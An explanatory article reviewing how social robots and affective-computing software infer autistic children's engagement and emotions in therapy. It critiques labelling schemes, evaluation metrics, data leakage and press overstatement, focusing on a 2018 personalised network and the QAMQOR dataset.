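# Robots and social AI that interpret children's behaviour in education and therapy, and the risks of misreading

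## From a child's behaviour to a machine's judgement

Social robots are built to interact with people through speech, gesture and expression. Researchers and companies have tried them as tutors, playmates and therapy aids for children. Some of these robots, like certain talking toys and classroom cameras, run software that infers a child's state from the child's face, gaze, voice or movement. Computer scientists call this affective computing. *Affective Computing Approaches in Child–Robot Interaction* (Cano, Vásconez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 105 studies of it with robots and children. Body movement served as evidence in 72 of the studies, the face in 68, gaze in 24, the voice in 23, and bodily signals such as heart rate in 18.

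In a typical therapy session, a small humanoid robot called NAO acts out sadness for a seven-year-old boy, and the therapist asks him to pick the card that shows the same emotion. He turns his head and looks at the wall. He may be bored, thinking about the answer, listening without looking, or so overwhelmed that he has stopped responding. The camera records much the same head turn in each case, but a prompt that would help a bored child would interrupt one who is thinking and could make things worse for one who is overwhelmed.

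Rudovic, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Engagement in Robot-Assisted Autism Therapy*, ran therapy sessions and had people score the videos, so they had to decide what looking away means. Their coders scored a child who looked away, seemed sleepy or watched passively as very low in arousal, meaning bored or uninterested. The researchers also noted that a child can look just as calm after shutting down from intense arousal. Rakhymbayeva, Amirova and Sandygulova (2021), in *A Long-Term Engagement with a Social Robot for Autism Therapy*, report that another trial, of rhythm and robot therapy, classed looking away as negative affect. Human coders can therefore label the same behaviour differently, depending on the rules they follow, before any machine is involved.

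### Why autistic children, and who works the robot

Autism affects how a person communicates and interacts with others, and 72 of the 105 studies in the review by Cano and colleagues concern autistic children. The usual argument for using robots is that they behave simply and predictably, are less intimidating than people, and can repeat an exercise without losing patience. Many autistic children seem to like robots, although Wrobel, Bartl-Pokorny and colleagues (2026), who wrote guidelines for emotion recognition in such sessions, say the reason is unclear. It is less clear whether liking the robots helps the children. A meta-analysis of 12 randomised trials, cited in the guidelines, found gains in social functioning but none in emotional or motor functioning.

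In many studies, a human operator, not the robot, watches the child and triggers the robot's words and gestures, usually without the child knowing. Researchers call this Wizard of Oz control. In Rudovic and colleagues' sessions, therapists set off NAO's expressions by remote control, and Wrobel and colleagues ran a humanoid robot called Kaspar the same way with 65 autistic children in four countries. When such a robot comforts a child at the right moment, the operator has read the child, so the session is no evidence that software could do the same.

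What the session does yield is recordings. *Personalized Machine Learning for Robot Perception of Affect and Engagement* (2018) drew on videos made with a "person behind the curtain" at the controls, in order to train software that might later take over the reading. There is a practical reason to want that: a therapist who has to work the robot has less attention left for the child. (Halfway arrangements also exist, in which the robot proposes an action and a therapist can overrule it.)

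### Attention, engagement and affect

Attention is the direction of a child's senses and thought towards one thing rather than another. A camera records only the visible part, mainly where the head and eyes point.

Affect means emotional state. Some researchers sort it into categories such as happiness, fear and anger, as 60 of the 105 studies did. Others score it on scales, usually valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which runs from calm to excited. A laughing child and a screaming child may both be high in arousal but differ in valence.

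Engagement broadly means a child's involvement in an activity, as judged from outward behaviour, but researchers define it in different ways. *Explorations in Engagement for Humans and Robots*, by Sidner, Lee and colleagues, defines it as the process by which people start, maintain and end their perceived connection to one another, a definition that much later work reuses. Rudovic and colleagues separate behavioural engagement (taking part in the task), affective engagement (interest in it) and cognitive engagement (the will to master something new). Rakhymbayeva, Tungatarova and colleagues (2026), in *QAMQOR*, a dataset from robot therapy with 34 autistic children, require sustained attention, active involvement and appropriate responsiveness. The word "appropriate" implies a standard for how a child should respond.

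Hriscu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Robots Intervene?*, define engagement as a person's willingness to keep interacting. They point out that someone busy with a task may look at the robot less without being any less willing. The boy facing the wall could therefore be fully engaged by their definition, even though he would not count as engaged under a rule about eye contact.

### From the camera to the robot's next move

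The system first records the child with a camera, a microphone and sometimes a wristband that measures heart rate and the skin's sweat response. Children are difficult to record with any of these. Wrobel and colleagues describe children who leave the frame, look down or cover their faces, fidgeting that corrupts the wristband data, and eye trackers that work only after a child has sat still and followed a series of points on a screen. A camera set too high biases emotion software towards anger, and one set too low towards surprise. Some children refuse to use the devices at all. The resulting gaps in the data are probably not random. A child who hides his face or pulls off the wristband may well be distressed, so data are likely to be missing when they are most needed.

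Software then converts the recording into numbers called features. For QAMQOR, Rakhymbayeva and colleagues took one video frame per second and ran programs that mark keypoints, the coordinates of landmarks such as an elbow or the corner of an eye. One of these programs, OpenPose, marks 70 points on the face and 25 on the body. It recovered 88.2% of the facial keypoints but only 68.2% of those on the right hand, and the researchers replaced each missing value with a zero. A hidden face therefore appears in the data as a run of zeros, and the behaviour a model associates with those zeros depends on what the other children with hidden faces were doing.

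A system that uses voice features, such as pitch, loudness and the amount of noise in the sound, also has to work out who spoke. Hong, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic Markers of Engagement in Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, analysed recordings of seven autistic children using a tutoring robot at home. The program that separated the speakers had an error rate of 29.9% against hand-made labels, so some of the parents' speech was presumably counted as the children's. They found that the children's voices were cleaner and less tense during engaged stretches, but the largest difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation, far too small to judge a single remark by.

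A model learns to recognise engagement from examples, which human coders create by watching the video and labelling each stretch. The labels in QAMQOR run from 1 to 5. A child who interacts spontaneously and completes the task gets a 5, and one who complies after two or three repetitions gets a 3. The coders judge this partly from what the therapist has just said, but the model has to predict the label from features that describe only the child's pose.

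Other schemes are cruder. *Exploring Speaker-Aware Engagement Modeling for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder* (2026) describes one for the home recordings that counted a child as engaged when listening or responding to the robot, using the tablet, or seeking guidance from someone in the room, and as disengaged otherwise. A child who stares at the ceiling while working out a sum would count as disengaged, unless the coder took the stare for listening. A model trained on the resulting label will reproduce the mistake.

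Researchers check labels by having several coders score the same stretches. For graded scores, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which approaches 1 when nearly all the differences between scores come from the children rather than the coders. The three QAMQOR coders reached an ICC of 0.826 on the one-fifth of recordings that they all scored. For categories, the usual measure is kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The coders of the home recordings reached a kappa of 0.84, according to *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children With Autism* (2019).

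Rudovic and colleagues' two coders agreed on 92.4% of engagement scores, 75.8% of valence scores and 67.4% of arousal scores. The order makes sense, since coders can score engagement by counting a therapist's prompts but have to judge arousal by eye. Agreement shows that the coders applied the scoring rule in the same way. But if the rule equates looking away with boredom, two careful coders will both wrongly score an overwhelmed child who looks away as bored.

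Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The result depends heavily on whose recordings are used, and Cano and colleagues found that some models in use with children had been trained on data from adults or the general population. Features that work for adults also do not always work for children. Funk, Withanage Don and colleagues (2026) tested ten sets of features in *Engagement Estimation in Human-Robot and Human-Human Interactions across Domain, Age and Culture*, as a starting point for a research contest. One set of voice features gave the best results on adult conversation. The same features did no better than chance with a model trained afresh on children playing with a robot, most of whom had played in silence.

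A trained model often produces a score, and someone has to choose the thresholds that turn the score into a category. *Multi-modal Active Learning From Human Data* (2019) divided an engagement scale from −1 to 1 into low (up to 0.5), medium (up to 0.8) and high. Three quarters of the scale is therefore "low", and a child whose score moves from 0.79 to 0.81 changes category without doing anything an onlooker would notice. If a robot acts on these categories, a threshold that flags disengagement sooner will catch more bored children, but the robot will also interrupt more children who are thinking.

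The robot then acts on its interpretation. Hriscu and colleagues had 32 adults prepare a patient's tray in a mock hospital, once with a robot that offered help only at selected moments and once with a robot that followed them about and prompted them when they turned or moved. If someone spoke while facing away, the insistent version could reply, "I would appreciate it if you look at me when we are talking". Participants rated it as more intrusive, 2.88 against 1.91 on a five-point scale, though 14 preferred it and 15 preferred the quieter one. Most four-year-olds, and most children who don't speak, couldn't report intrusiveness on a questionnaire as these adults did.

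*Development and evaluation of robotic detection technology for assessing autism* offers some evidence about which children such prompts would reach. Its robot told stories to children and prompted them when it detected atypical gaze. Children who scored in the autistic range on a standard assessment received significantly more prompts than the others. That robot was an assessment tool, so it was meant to show a difference between the groups. A tutoring robot that followed the same rule would interrupt autistic children most. A prompt also changes the next reading. When the robot speaks, the boy who was thinking looks up, and the software registers renewed engagement and logs the needless interruption as a success.

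### Three ways of getting a child wrong

A miss occurs when the software fails to detect a state that is present. For example, the boy is overwhelmed, but the software reports nothing unusual and the robot moves on to the next card. A false alarm occurs when the software detects a state that is absent, such as when it flags the boy as disengaged while he is thinking. Which error does more harm depends on what happens next. Needless encouragement does little harm once, but more if the robot repeats it thirty times.

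A system can correctly measure something other than what its users want to know. *User Experience Estimation in Human-Robot Interaction Via Multi-Instance Learning* (2025) gives the example of someone who keeps eye contact with a robot and scores as highly engaged while feeling uncomfortable or frustrated. The score is correct by its own definition, but it is a mistake to treat it as a sign that the person is comfortable, learning, or getting better at interacting with people. On the last point, *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (Meng, 2026) reports a trial in which high engagement did not guarantee improvement. Better cameras and more data reduce misses and false alarms but do not prevent this mistake. Testing the system against the coders' labels cannot expose it either, because the labels measure the same thing as the score. There is also a larger doubt about how far outward expression shows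 feeling at all.

### What the scores mean

Suppose that coders have labelled 100 seconds of video and judged the child engaged for 70 of them and disengaged for 30. A system that always answers "engaged" is 70% accurate but useless for detecting disengagement. Its recall for disengagement, the share of the 30 disengaged seconds that it detects, is zero. Its precision, the share of its detections that are correct, is undefined because it makes no detections.

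Kappa exposes the trick by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The coders answered "engaged" 70% of the time and the system 100% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Observed agreement is also 0.7, so kappa is zero.

A second system flags 30 seconds as disengaged and is right about 18 of them, so it raises 12 false alarms. It also misses 12 disengaged seconds. Chance agreement for this system is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

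| | Always answers "engaged" | Flags 30 seconds, 18 of them correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 76% |
| Recall for disengagement | 0% | 60% |
| Precision for disengagement | no detections | 60% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.43 |

Accuracy barely distinguishes a system that always gives the same answer from one with moderate skill. Rakhymbayeva and colleagues calculate that always answering "engaged" on the QAMQOR recordings gives 70.3% accuracy and a kappa of zero. Anyone who reads that a system is "72% accurate" at detecting engagement needs to know what accuracy it would get by always giving the most common answer.

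Another measure, AUROC, is calculated from the system's scores without setting a threshold. It is the probability that the system ranks a random disengaged second as more disengaged than a random engaged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't measure how many false alarms a robot will raise at the threshold its makers choose. If the state being detected is rare, most alarms can be false even when the AUROC is high.

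The contest that Funk and colleagues ran in 2026 included recordings of children playing freely with a robot. The best entries reached a kappa of 0.46 for social engagement (whether the child plays alone, alongside the partner or together with it) and 0.58 for engagement in the task, compared with 0.09 and 0.24 for the organisers' own simple models. Both scores are still well below the 0.84 between the human coders of the home recordings, though those coders had only two categories to choose from and the contest had four or five. The organisers also made the test easier by scoring entries only on video frames where all the coders had agreed, which would have excluded a look at the wall that one coder took for boredom and another for thought.

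## A therapy robot tuned to each child: the study in Japan and Serbia

Autistic children show interest or distress in such different ways that a model fitted to a whole group may suit few of them. *Personalized Machine Learning for Robot Perception of Affect and Engagement* (2018), which has 267 citations in Scopus, describes an attempt to adjust the model to each child. Ognjen Rudovic and four colleagues, most at the MIT Media Lab, built a neural network that estimates a child's valence, arousal and engagement during therapy with the robot NAO. Some layers of the network are shared by all the children, while others are specific to one child.

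### One session per child

The recordings came from a 2017 study in which Rudovic and colleagues compared children in two countries. They cover 35 autistic children, 17 in Japan and 18 in Serbia, aged 3 to 13. The team left out a nineteenth Serbian child, whose recording was poor. Each child met the robot, NAO, once, for about 25 minutes. After some free play, the therapist asked the child to match cards to NAO's expressions, then recognise the emotions, then imitate them, and finally work out how NAO would feel in a short story, though not every child got that far.

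A background camera and microphone recorded the session, and a wristband measured heart rate, skin temperature, sweat response and movement. Five therapists, two from Japan and three from Serbia, later watched the recordings and continuously scored valence, arousal and engagement on scales from −1 to 1. They disagreed a good deal about these states, which the network was supposed to learn. Their agreement (ICC) averaged 0.53 for valence, 0.52 for arousal and 0.61 for engagement. The QAMQOR coders, who had only five levels to choose from, agreed much more closely.

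### Inside the network

The dataset has nearly 400 features for each moment of a session, including the positions of facial landmarks and joints, the direction of the head and eyes, qualities of the sound, and the wristband readings. It covers about 500,000 moments, roughly ten per second. At least one kind of signal was missing in 48% of the data, for example because the child's face was out of view or the child had refused the wristband. According to MIT News' *Personalized "deep learning" equips robots for autism therapy*, one four-year-old girl hid behind her mother at first but was laughing by the end.

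The first layer deals with these gaps. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into fewer numbers (here 250) and then tries to rebuild the input from them. To do that well it has to learn which signals tend to occur together. It might learn, for instance, that a jolt in the wristband's motion sensor usually comes with a moving arm in the video, so that losing one of the two does less damage. The team also made this layer predict the therapists' scores. Training minimised a weighted sum of the two errors:

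total error = 0.2 × error in rebuilding the signals + 0.8 × error in predicting the scores

Because of the heavier weight on the scores, the layer mostly keeps what helps to predict the therapists' judgement.

Next, the network adds a therapist's 15 ratings of the child on the Childhood Autism Rating Scale (CARS), which covers areas such as imitation, fear and verbal communication. A higher total means more pronounced autistic traits. The therapists filled in the scale after the session, so a robot interpreting a child live would need ratings from an earlier visit.

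The network then branches into a layer for the Japanese children and another for the Serbian children. Each country's branch divides into boys and girls, and each of those ends in layers for individual children. The team first trained a shared network on all the children and copied its weights into every branch. It then retrained each child's path through the network on that child's data, keeping the rest frozen, and finally adjusted the child's own layers separately. For a Serbian boy, the early layers have learned from all 35 children, the Serbian layer from 18, the layer for Serbian boys from 14, and the last layers from him.

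### Which children gained

To measure the benefit, the team compared the personalised network with the shared one.

| | Valence | Arousal | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between therapists (ICC) | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Shared network against the labels (ICC) | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Personalised network against the labels (ICC) | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Children with significantly better estimates after personalisation | 24 of 35 | 23 of 35 | 31 of 35 |

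Averaged over the three states, personalisation raised the ICC from 0.54 to 0.59, a modest gain. Linear regression, the simplest method tried, reached 0.18, and support-vector regression, an older technique, reached 0.50. The gain from personalisation was fairly widespread for engagement, but only 15 children had significantly better estimates for all three states. The significance tests used ten random divisions of the same single session, so they don't show that a child's gain would last until the next visit.

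The personalised network did worse than the shared one on the only two girls in the Japanese group. (One passage of the paper counts one girl, but the results and the table of participants count two.) The layer for Japanese girls was trained only on their recordings, and the network overfitted, learning quirks of the training samples that did not hold for the rest of the session. The shared network, trained on all the children, was steadier. The paper cites a ratio of four boys diagnosed with autism for every girl, so a design that separates the sexes will often leave the girls' branch short of data.

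Personalisation also made little difference for roughly the quarter of children on whom the shared network performed worst. Most of the benefit went to children in the middle of the range. The team thinks this is because the worst-read children vary most in how they express themselves, and the network needs more data from them. A therapist would presumably want a personal model most for these children.

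In one session that the paper plots in detail, the network estimated the child's engagement and arousal closely but overestimated valence. A therapist relying on those estimates would think the child had enjoyed the session more than the human coders had judged.

### Did the robot beat the experts?

The therapists' average agreement with one another was 0.553, and the network scored 0.59. MIT News gave the network's score as 60 percent and said that human observers usually reach 50 to 55 percent. *Teaching robots how to interact with children with autism*, an article from the European Commission's research news service, CORDIS, said the network's level of agreement was higher than human experts had achieved with each other.

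The human figure comes from comparing one therapist with another, while the network's comes from comparing its output with an average of therapists' ratings, which cancels out much of the individual error. The team also left out the two of the five therapists who agreed least with the others, which made the average even less noisy.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each therapist's score is made up of a part that all therapists share and an error that is the therapist's own. With an agreement of 0.553, the shared part accounts for 0.553 of the variation in one therapist's scores and the error for 0.447. Averaging three therapists keeps the shared part and cuts the error to a third, 0.149. For two sets of scores, the ICC is twice their covariance divided by the sum of their variances. If a fourth therapist scored the same recording, the ICC with the average of the other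 three would be

ICC = (2 × 0.553) / (1 + 0.553 + 0.149) = 0.65

On these assumptions, an ordinary therapist would match the labels better than the network did, without having trained on them. The true figure could differ somewhat, since real coders' errors are unlikely to be equal or fully independent. Even in the comparison used in the publicity, the network scored slightly below the therapists on valence, 0.52 against 0.53.

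The test was also easy. The team split each child's data at random, using 40% for training, 20% for choosing the model's settings and 40% for testing. If they split it moment by moment, as the description suggests, about 87% of the test moments lie within a fifth of a second of a training moment from the same child. The child's posture and the therapists' scores cannot change much in that time. MIT Media Lab's *Personalized Machine Learning for Autism Therapy* describes the test material as "new data from therapy sessions", but it was new only in that the network had not trained on those particular moments.

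The paper defends the split as realistic because a therapist could label part of a child's data and leave the rest to the software. That would mean labelling the equivalent of 15 minutes of a 25-minute session to get estimates for the other ten. Training on one visit and predicting the next would have been a stricter test, but each child had only one session. The group did test its methods on children left out of training. In *CultureNet*, which used face images of 30 children from Asia and Europe, Rudovic, Utsumi and colleagues (2018) found that models performed poorly on such children, but significantly better after training on a small amount of the child's own data.

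Some press coverage misreported the ICC as a success rate. Science Focus' *Deep learning robots could help treat kids with autism* reported that the system agreed with five experts "60 per cent of the time", and Popular Mechanics wrote that the robot correctly interpreted a child's reaction 60 percent of the time. An ICC of 0.6 doesn't mean either of these things, because the measure compares scores on a continuous scale rather than counting right answers.

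*Personalized Machine Learning for Robot Perception of Affect and Engagement* is more careful than its publicity. It states that the result does not imply that humans are worse at estimating affect and engagement, only that the network is more consistent and less biased. The claim about consistency is fair, since a trained network gives the same answer every time it processes the same recording. "Less biased" is harder to accept, because the network would have learned any bias the therapists shared. The selection rule also allows all three retained therapists to be Serbian, even for a Japanese child.

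No robot acted on these estimates, because the team ran the network on the recordings afterwards. The CORDIS article says the results shaped later therapy sessions, but the data contain no later sessions. The study therefore does not show whether a robot that adapted to such estimates would help a child, or how a child would react to a badly timed prompt.

### Engagement in two countries

Rudovic and colleagues had already found differences in engagement between the Japanese and Serbian children in their 2017 comparison. On a scale from 0 to 5, the Japanese children averaged 4.68 when matching cards, 4.47 when recognising emotions and 4.07 when imitating them. The Serbian children averaged 3.85, 3.36 and 3.23. The gap closed in the story task, perhaps because the children who reached it were mostly coping well already.

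The outward signs of engagement also differed between the countries. In Serbia, children with higher average engagement tended to look happier (a correlation of 0.69 with valence). In Japan, they tended to look more excited (0.74 with arousal, against 0.49 with valence). Japanese children who ignored the prompts or walked away averaged −1.25 for arousal on a scale from −2 to 2, while Serbian children doing the same averaged −0.40. A system that used low arousal to detect disengagement would therefore have missed more disengaged children in Serbia than in Japan. Facial expressiveness did not correlate significantly with engagement in either country.

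The team used a program that estimates how strongly each input raises or lowers the network's output, and found that body features affected the engagement estimate in opposite directions in the two groups. Rudovic told MIT News that Japanese children moved more when they were highly engaged, whereas large movements in Serbian children went with disengagement. A robot adjusted to the Japanese group might therefore score a restless Serbian child as highly engaged and continue a task the child wanted to stop.

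It is much less certain that culture explains this. The Serbian children were older on average (9.4 years against 7.6) and had more pronounced autistic traits, with a mean CARS total of 40.3 against 31.8. The rooms may also have mattered, since the coding instructions mention wiggling "in the chair" for Serbia and "on the floor" for Japan, and a child on the floor has more room to move. Equipment played a part too. The Serbian children's movements often disrupted the wristband readings, and the network did much worse in Serbia than in Japan when it had only those readings.

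Rudovic and colleagues tried to rule out one of these explanations by comparing eight children from each country whose CARS totals lay between 33 and 43. The difference in engagement remained, with borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05). They thought culture was the most likely remaining cause but made no causal claim because the children varied so widely within each country. The matching depends on the Japanese and Serbian therapists, who each rated the children they worked with, having used the scale in the same way.

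Rating scales may not be culturally neutral. Atherton and Cross, in *Does the study of culture enrich our understanding of autism*, compare the standard American diagnostic criteria with Western and Japanese customs and argue that ideas of normal behaviour are partly subjective. AlphaGalileo's research press release *Cross-Cultural Differences in the Socio-Cognitive Abilities of Non-Autistic and Autistic Individuals* says that people in different cultures interpret eye contact and gestures differently, yet current assessments largely reflect Western norms. If CARS does too, each child's ratings bring a cultural judgement into the network. The therapists in the 2017 study were also told to judge valence and arousal by signs common among non-autistic people.

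Nationality may be a poor guide to an individual child. Seven children in the 2017 study, three Japanese and four Serbian, looked unhappy and passive to the coders but were relatively engaged in the tasks. They tended to have higher CARS scores, and Rudovic and colleagues suggest that their feelings may have been harder to judge. Rudovic and colleagues also propose using mood as a stand-in for engagement, but a robot that did this would misjudge these children.

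### Personalisation since 2018

After the study came out, MIT Media Lab told parents that the technology needed more work with clinicians before everyday use, and that the team was planning large clinical trials. CORDIS's *Automated Measurement of Engagement Level of Children with Autism Spectrum Conditions*, the project's report for the year to September 2019, describes eight weeks of new recordings in schools, demonstrations at science fairs, and visits to schools in London and Boston where children and teachers responded well, but it lists no large clinical trials. The report concludes that the models also work for typically developing children, but gives no accuracy figures for these children.

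Researchers have since looked for ways to personalise with fewer labels. The 2018 paper suggested active learning, in which a person labels only the moments where the software's estimates are uncertain. *Toward Personalized Affect-Aware Socially Assistive Robot Tutors in Long-Term Interventions* (2021) cites one such system, which estimates engagement from video. Active learning reduces the therapist's work, but someone who can interpret the child still has to label those moments.

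*Designing Social Robots for Inclusive Child Wellbeing Assessment* (2026) consulted communities concerned with developmental language disorder and forced migration about robots that would ask children about their wellbeing. Participants doubted that a one-size-fits-all robot could make a meaningful assessment. Like the 2018 team, they wanted the robot to adapt in layers, including one for culture, but they also listed a child's interests, way of communicating and previous experiences, none of which had a layer in the 2018 team's network. They also suggested that an adult could help the child and the robot communicate.

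## Testing on children the system has never met: the QAMQOR dataset

When a therapist first uses engagement software with a child, the software has not been trained on recordings of that child. The personalised network of 2018 was tested only on children whose recordings it had trained on. In October 2026, Rakhymbayeva and colleagues at two universities in Kazakhstan published QAMQOR, a dataset that lets researchers measure how much accuracy such software loses with a new child.

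### The recordings

The dataset covers 34 autistic children aged 3 to 12 (average age 5.7) who had therapy at a children's rehabilitation centre. Thirty-two were boys, and 12 also had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Twenty-three were non-verbal, so most of the children could not have told anyone in words if the software misjudged them.

The children had 187 sessions with the robot NAO, each lasting 10 to 20 minutes, for a total of about 47 hours. The therapist chose three to six activities per session and started each one by hand. NAO might dance, act out a fairy tale, ask the child to touch part of its body, or demonstrate a handshake for the child to copy.

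Each second of video has a label from 1 to 5. Only a fifth of the recordings went to all three coders, so most labels rest on one person's judgement. The dataset also has a simpler label, engaged or disengaged.

### Recognising the child instead of the behaviour

Suppose a boy was engaged for 95% of one session. If some seconds of that session are used for training and the rest for testing, a model can learn to label a body of his size, seen from that angle, as "engaged". It will then be right 95% of the time on the test seconds without having learned anything about how engaged children behave, and what it learned won't help it judge a different boy. Computer scientists call this leakage, because the training data contain information about the test answers.

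Leakage can occur even though the QAMQOR models use the coordinates of landmarks on the face, body and hands instead of pictures. The coordinates still reflect a child's build and the position of the camera, and neighbouring seconds look alike, as they did in the test of the 2018 network. If a random 80% of all seconds go into training, a test second has a 96% chance (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) of having at least one immediate neighbour in the training data, so a model can do well on the test largely by memorising that data.

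Rakhymbayeva and colleagues therefore divided the data in four ways, each time using 80% for training and 20% for testing:

- The random split ignores which child or session a second comes from.
- The activity-independent split holds back whole activities. A model might train on songs and stories and meet the dances only in the test, but with children it has already seen.
- The session-independent split holds back whole sessions, though other sessions with the same child may be in the training data.
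- The child-independent split holds back every recording of some of the children. It is the closest to what happens when a new child arrives at a clinic.

### Scores on familiar and unfamiliar children

The team tried seven models: logistic regression, four models built from decision trees, and two neural networks that process ten seconds of landmarks as a sequence. Testing each model on every combination of six landmark sets, four splits and two kinds of label made 336 tests. On average, the models classified seconds as engaged or disengaged with 72.5% accuracy, barely above the 70.3% from labelling every second "engaged". The mean kappa was 0.08. On the five-level scale, accuracy averaged 34.7%, against 30.4% for always choosing the most common level.

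Because accuracy says so little here, the team relied mainly on a measure called macro-F1. The F1 score for one label combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. A system that always predicts "engaged" has an F1 of 0.83 for engagement and 0 for disengagement, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.41.

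| Split | Engaged or not, all models | Five levels, all models | Five levels, XGBoost only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| New activity | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| New session | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| New child | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Always the commonest answer | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

XGBoost, one of the tree-based models, had the best five-level results, but it scored more than twice as high on the random split as on new children. The random-split result alone would have made it seem moderately useful.

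The bottom row of the table makes the scores on new children look better than they are. A program that ignored the child and guessed each level at random, as often as it occurs in the data, would have precision and recall for each level equal to that level's share of the data. Its five F1 scores would add up to 1, so its macro-F1 would be 0.20. XGBoost did about as well as this on new children.

A single split of the children could have been unrepresentative, so the team also ran XGBoost five times, testing it on a different fifth of the children each time. Kappa was 0.04 for distinguishing engaged from disengaged and 0.03 for the five levels. Five-level accuracy was 28.1%, lower than if the model had always predicted the most common level.

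A version of XGBoost that also received averages and changes over ten seconds was slightly better than the ordinary version at telling whether a new child was engaged (0.49 against 0.46), but slightly worse on the random split. This makes sense if movement over several seconds carries some information about engagement, while a single frame is enough to find a near-duplicate in the training data.

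The neural networks mostly gave the most common answer. They did so most consistently on the random split, which is odd because leakage should have made that test the easiest. This may be because the random split shuffled the seconds before the software grouped them into tens, so the networks received sequences that mixed data from different children. The paper doesn't discuss this possibility. The team did not tune the networks and treats their scores as a lower bound.

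#### Body and face

Body landmarks were more informative than facial landmarks. For the five levels, macro-F1 averaged 0.24 to 0.26 with body landmarks and 0.20 to 0.22 with the face alone. The team suggests that posture, movement and attempts at imitation are better signs of engagement in therapy than facial cues.

That is plausible for these sessions, where children were often supposed to dance or copy a movement, but it may not hold for a child doing sums at a table. The landmark programs also found the body in every frame, but not always the face. The averages include the random split, on which body landmarks produced the highest scores of all, so part of their advantage may come from recognising a child by build.

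#### Making the rare labels count

A model trained mostly on seconds labelled "engaged" can keep its errors low by rarely predicting "disengaged". To counter this, the team retrained the models with class balancing, which gives errors on rare labels more weight during training. XGBoost's average kappa for engaged or disengaged rose from 0.13 to 0.20, while its accuracy fell from 73.3% to 65.7%. One of the neural networks gained 0.04 in kappa, but its accuracy fell from 72.1% to 52.9%.

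The balanced XGBoost is less accurate than a system that always predicts "engaged", but more useful to a therapist who wants to know when a child has lost interest. It would also raise more false alarms. Balancing did not change which models did best, and for the five levels it raised XGBoost's kappa only from 0.14 to 0.15.

### How far the result generalises

All the recordings come from one centre, one type of robot and one therapy programme. The dataset includes two girls, too few to tell how well the models work for girls. At one frame per second, the data can also miss a quick glance or a flinch.

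The models had no sound either. Adding it might raise the scores simply because the software could then count the therapist's prompts. *Exploring Speaker-Aware Engagement Modeling for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, which used home recordings, hints at this. For two of the seven children, the caregiver's voice predicted the child's engagement better than the child's own voice did. Predictions from voices alone were weak, with an AUROC of about 0.6, even though that study's models had trained on each child's earlier sessions.

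More capable models might well do better than those tested on QAMQOR. Funk and colleagues ran a contest that held back whole sessions for testing, and the winning entry, which used multimodal language models, scored far higher than the organisers' own. The organisers provided only 17 child–robot sessions for training and validation, so a small dataset does not rule out progress. However, they do not describe the children as autistic.

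Results are scarcer for autistic children who were not in the software's training data. Lemler, Kleber and colleagues (2025), in *Semi‐Automated Multi‐Label Classification of Autistic Mannerisms by Machine Learning*, trained a neural network to detect arm flapping and jumping in videos of 52 autistic preschoolers, and tested it on children excluded from the training data. Accuracy was 70.2%, but the F1 score was only 31.8%, even though flapping and jumping are far easier to see than engagement and the two coders agreed well about both movements. The network performed poorly partly because it received the arm positions of up to five people in the room, with nothing to identify which one was the child.

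Lemler and colleagues point out that earlier video studies usually put sequences from the same child in both the training and test data. One of these studies reported between 90.3% and 99.6% accuracy. It detected different movements, such as sitting and standing, so this overlap may not explain the whole difference.

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure in *A Tangible Multimodal Sensing Interface for Collaborative Task Engagement*. They gave 15 autistic children a soft ball full of sensors to use as a game controller, and their model distinguished engaged from disengaged play with 83% balanced accuracy, the average of the recall for each label. By the same measure, XGBoost averaged 55% on QAMQOR, or 61% with class balancing. The comparison is fair only if no child's recordings were in both the training and test data. Their task was also easier in one respect, because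 engagement meant taking part in the game, and the controller registers a child's grip, movements and button presses during play.

#### Which recordings other researchers can use

Such comparisons would be easier if researchers tested their models on the same recordings, divided in the same way. Few have been able to, because videos of disabled children are private. *Engagnition* (Kim, Seong and colleagues, 2024), which presents a dataset from a colour-matching game, lists six earlier studies of engagement in autistic children or teenagers. Only one of the six, a study of seven children, had publicly available data.

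| Dataset | Autistic children | Activity | Main data | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan and Serbia recordings | 35, aged 3–13 | Therapy with NAO | Video, sound, ratings of affect and engagement | On request |
| DE-ENIGMA | 128 | Emotion lessons from a robot or an adult | Video, sound, depth | Restricted |
| DREAM | 61, aged 3–6 | Therapy with a robot or a person | Gaze, head and body movement | On request |
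| Engagnition | 57, aged 4–16 | Colour-matching game | Skin response and temperature, movement, gaze | Public |
| QAMQOR | 34, aged 3–12 | Therapy with NAO | Face, body and hand landmarks | Public |

The access column follows Rakhymbayeva and colleagues, but *Computer vision in autism spectrum disorder research*, a review of studies from 2009 to 2019, calls DE-ENIGMA free and publicly available. That dataset is also smaller for training purposes than its total of 128 children suggests, since experts had annotated the data of only 50 of them.

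QAMQOR is one of the smaller datasets. According to its makers, it is the only one in their comparison with fixed splits, so another team can test a new model on exactly the same unseen children. Engagnition would be better for studying girls because it includes 17.

### What the labels reward

Even if a model predicted the labels perfectly for every new child, it would be unclear what it had learned to detect. The lowest level on the QAMQOR scale, "non-compliance", covers a child who is unwilling to join in, pays no attention and does not react to the therapist. At level 2, "indifferent", the child follows the rules only after the therapist has asked more than three times. At level 3 the child needs two or three repetitions, and at level 4 the child follows directions the first time but needs help, such as pointing. Only level 5 requires spontaneous interaction as well as completed tasks.

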